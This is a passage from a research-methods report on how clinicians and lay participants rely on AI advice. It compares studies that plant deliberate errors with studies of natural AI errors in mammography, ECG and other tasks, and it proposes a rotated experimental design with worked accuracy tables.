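*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea in a preregistered experiment with 577 American adults, who were not clinicians. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

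Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth, so the bids measure how far they were willing to rely on the tool.

As the researchers had predicted, reliance fell as errors increased. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25, p = 0.16). Their third hypothesis, that this difference would be larger when there were several errors, was not supported either. Their fourth was that errors on easy diagrams would reduce bids at least as much as a larger set of errors on hard diagrams,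 with two more errors in it, within a margin of 5 cents. This held for three easy errors against five hard ones, but narrowly failed for one against three.

Anthis and colleagues had expected easy errors to matter more than hard ones, partly because earlier experiments, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, found that people judged an AI less accurate after it failed on easy tasks. In their own survey, participants' expectations of AI also fell more after easy errors (p = 0.036, apparently on a one-sided test). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. So easy errors may damage people's opinion of a tool without much changing whether they use it.

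It isn't clear how much of this carries over to reader studies. Offering to pay for a tool is different from giving up your own diagnosis because the tool disagrees. Participants also saw every failure and then a summary of the results. Readers in a planted-error study usually get no feedback, so an error can reduce their trust only if they notice it. They are more likely to notice it on an easy case. Planted errors on easy cases could therefore reduce later deference more than those on hard cases, even if every noticed error reduced trust by the same amount.

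*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), an older set of experiments, measured reliance on AI during the difficult task itself. Participants, who were recruited online and again were not clinicians, worked out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Participants who saw only its suggestion accepted wrong ones more often in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in 10 by 10 mazes. The researchers attribute this to effort, since checking a suggestion takes longer in a bigger maze. In a later experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

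Vasconcelos and colleagues counted every accepted wrong suggestion as overreliance, so their measure has the same weakness as the 70% and 76% in the ultrasound study. Someone who gets lost in a large maze and picks one of the three wrong exits at random will match the AI's wrong exit a third of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time across all maze sizes, so coincidence should account for only five or six percentage points of the overreliance rate on average. It probably accounts for more in the larger mazes, where overreliance seemed higher.

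### How convincing the wrong output is

The display changed how many people accepted a wrong suggestion, even when the task stayed the same. In one version of the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares), the AI drew its route and coloured it blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 participants who were given this version never accepted a wrong exit.

Physicians also seem to respond to how well supported an answer looks. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered clinical questions alone and with a language model that cited sources. When they had been right alone and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. They kept it 92% of the time when they judged that none of the cited sources supported the model's answer, and 35% of the time when they judged that at least one did. Some may have seen support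 because the answer had already persuaded them, and the questions with plausible-looking sources may also have been harder. Still, a planted-error study could find strong or weak deference depending on whether its wrong answers come with good references.

Two groups can find their cases equally difficult and still lose different amounts of accuracy to misleading advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts doing an art task with professionals doing a dermatology task. On the cases with misleading advice, both groups would have been right 51% of the time alone. The advice lowered accuracy by 17 points for the non-experts and 7 for the professionals. The paper treats this contrast as purely descriptive because the people and tasks were so different, but unaided accuracy clearly can't predict the loss by itself.

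A planted error can be more or less convincing than a natural one. Readers could easily take the one-grade shifts in Pesapane and colleagues' study for an ordinary difference of opinion, but advanced residents in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study saw through most of the much larger shifts in risk estimates. Natural errors also vary in how convincing they are. The stroke software's false marks were more persuasive on normally bright tissue than at the edge of the brain. When an investigator labels a clear chest X-ray "Abnormal", the image may contain nothing that a reader could mistake for disease.

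Real software may also give low confidence scores to its wrong findings, as it did for one false alarm in the study by Taib and colleagues. A planted label without a score doesn't give readers this clue, and investigators who add a score have to decide how much confidence it should show in a wrong label.

### Error rates far above those in practice

Errors are usually much more common in planted-error studies than in clinical work. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions on 12 of 40 mammograms, and Sánchez cites this as one reason not to apply their figures directly to practice. Studies of natural errors can have the same problem. Taib and colleagues filled almost half of their set with cases that the AI had got wrong.

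This enrichment changes how often the AI's negative and positive results are correct. In Taib and colleagues' test set, 14 of the 20 women with a negative AI result had cancer. In the UCLA data described earlier, only about 0.2% of women whom the AI cleared on three-dimensional mammograms had cancer, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Of the AI's 40 positive results in the test set, 26 were correct, whereas most positive results in screening are false. A reader who learned from the test set how much to trust the AI would trust its negative results too little in the clinic and its positive results too much.

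The 0.2% is less impressive than it sounds because breast cancer is rare in screening. Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), puts its prevalence in North American screening at about 0.4%, so software that cleared every woman would be wrong in only about 0.4% of cases. He also notes that people miss a target more often when it is rare. If the same is true of checking an AI for mistakes, clinicians may miss a larger share of its errors when they are rare than in an experiment where a third of the output is wrong.

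The bids in the diagram experiment also suggest that a high error rate makes people somewhat less reliant on a tool, though by less than the errors warrant. Based on the tool's record alone, the chance of 50 cents was worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents, but the actual bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may also have affected the bids. If clinicians respond similarly, a study with an unrealistically high error rate will understate deference, but perhaps not by much.

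In some fields the error rate in practice is high. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared software readings of ECGs from 526 patients with the researchers' own analysis and found about 39% of the software readings wrong. (The abstract also mentions 193 misread ECGs, which would be 37%.) An experiment with many wrong outputs is therefore less artificial for ECGs than for mammograms.

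ECGs also allow a rough comparison between planted and natural errors. Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, gave 30 junior doctors a single computer diagnosis for each of 100 ECGs and deliberately made half of the diagnoses wrong. Cardiology trainees agreed with the wrong diagnoses 31% of the time, and trainees in other specialties did so 42% of the time. In Swedish primary care, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* found 89 patients in whom the software had wrongly reported one of these two rhythm disorders. Their doctors failed to correct the error in 36 patients (40%), and 12 of the patients were given blood thinners they did not need.

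The similar percentages don't show that planted errors predict the response to natural ones. There are no unaided readings from the Swedish doctors, so some of the 36 may have made the same mistake without the software. They also saw one kind of false alarm, whereas the trainees saw many kinds of wrong diagnosis. Novotny and colleagues point out that a real program's error rate depends on the abnormalities in the tracings. Planting errors at random removes that link between error and case.

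### A design that uses both kinds of error

An experiment could measure how the same readers respond to natural and planted errors by applying the rotation described earlier to 30 cases that a real AI got wrong and 30 that it got right. The design below was devised for this report, since no published study appears to have used it.

| Cases | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-wrong 1–10 | No output | Corrected output | AI's own error |
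| AI-wrong 11–20 | Corrected output | AI's own error | No output |
| AI-wrong 21–30 | AI's own error | No output | Corrected output |
| AI-right 31–40 | No output | AI's own output | Planted error |
| AI-right 41–50 | AI's own output | Planted error | No output |
| AI-right 51–60 | Planted error | No output | AI's own output |

Each reader sees 20 cases without output, 20 with right output and 20 with wrong output.

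Suppose the 30 AI-wrong cases have the same mix of easy and hard as the AI's natural errors in the 100-case example, and the AI-right cases have the same mix as the cases it got right there. As before, wrong output lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on easy cases and 30 on hard ones. Correct output raises accuracy from 95% to 97% on easy cases and from 60% to 80% on hard ones.

| | No output | Right output | Wrong output |
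|---|---|---|---|
| AI-right cases | 90.2% | 94.7% | 81.8% |
| AI-wrong cases | 71.7% | 85.7% | 50.0% |

An ordinary study with only aided readings would report just the 94.7% and the 50.0%. The other four figures make it possible to divide the gap between them into its components.

| Quantity | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aided gap | AI-right with right output − AI-wrong with wrong output | 44.7 points |
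| Unaided gap | AI-right − AI-wrong, both without output | 18.6 |
| Gain on AI-right cases | Right output − no output | 4.5 |
| Same-case loss from natural errors | AI-wrong: no output − wrong output | 21.7 |
| Loss from planted errors | AI-right: no output − wrong output | 8.4 |
| Advice effect on AI-wrong cases | Right output − wrong output | 35.7 |
| Advice effect on AI-right cases | Right output − wrong output | 12.9 |

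Planted errors lower accuracy by 13 points less than natural ones here, entirely because the mix of cases differs. In a real experiment, some of the difference might also arise because one kind of error was more convincing. Investigators could separate these two causes by choosing AI-right cases that match the AI-wrong ones in difficulty, with 10 easy and 20 hard. Planted errors would then also lower accuracy by 21.7 points if they were just as convincing as natural ones. But the matched cases would no longer represent those the AI usually gets right, so the unaided and aided gaps would lose their ordinary meaning. Matching also requires other readers to measure case difficulty beforehand.

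The design needs many cases and readers. An AI that errs on 12% of cases has to process about 250 to produce 30 errors. With 30 readers, each figure in the table of accuracies would rest on 300 readings, and the difference between the natural and planted losses would have a margin of error of at least 9 points. The study could easily miss a true difference of 13 points.

To lower the share of outputs that are wrong from half to 12%, investigators would have to add about 127 cases on which every reader sees correct output, so each reader would read 187 cases instead of 60. They would also have to make corrected and planted outputs look exactly like the real ones, including any score or heatmap. Readers would have to understand that "no output" does not mean "nothing found". Even if they do, working with the AI on the surrounding cases may change how carefully they search the cases without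 it.

Several studies have used parts of this design. Novotny and colleagues had trainees read all 100 ECGs both with and without a computer diagnosis, and half the trainees started with each condition. But the researchers do not describe showing some trainees a right diagnosis and others a wrong one for the same ECG. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) included an unaided comparison without a second session. Each physician decided how to treat four to six patients described in writing and received AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. Of the 225 unaided decisions, 47% were optimal according to an expert panel.

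In a study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues comparing two versions of an AI, clinicians judged the cause of respiratory failure in nine written cases, two of them without AI (HealthDay, 2023). Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 points with a standard model that explained its predictions and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased one. Biased output may resemble natural errors more closely than random errors do, because real systems tend to fail in patterns. But these figures are averages for each model, so they don't isolate how clinicians respond to a wrong answer on a particular patient.

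No study appears to have shown readers a corrected version of a real AI's natural errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* comes closest, but it removed wrong predictions instead of correcting them. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it, three of them from a set the AI had predicted inaccurately. One group saw the inaccurate predictions, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you". A clinician may take that message as a sign that the case is difficult or that there is nothing definite to find, so it isn't the same as having no AI. Withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more conditions.

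Pesapane and colleagues may already have the data to test whether planted errors predict the response to real ones. AuntMinnieEurope reports that 70% of their mammograms kept the AI's original output, and some of those 140 original grades were presumably wrong. The researchers also have unaided readings of every mammogram, so they could calculate the same-case loss for the natural errors and for the planted ones, then compare the two losses at similar levels of unaided accuracy.
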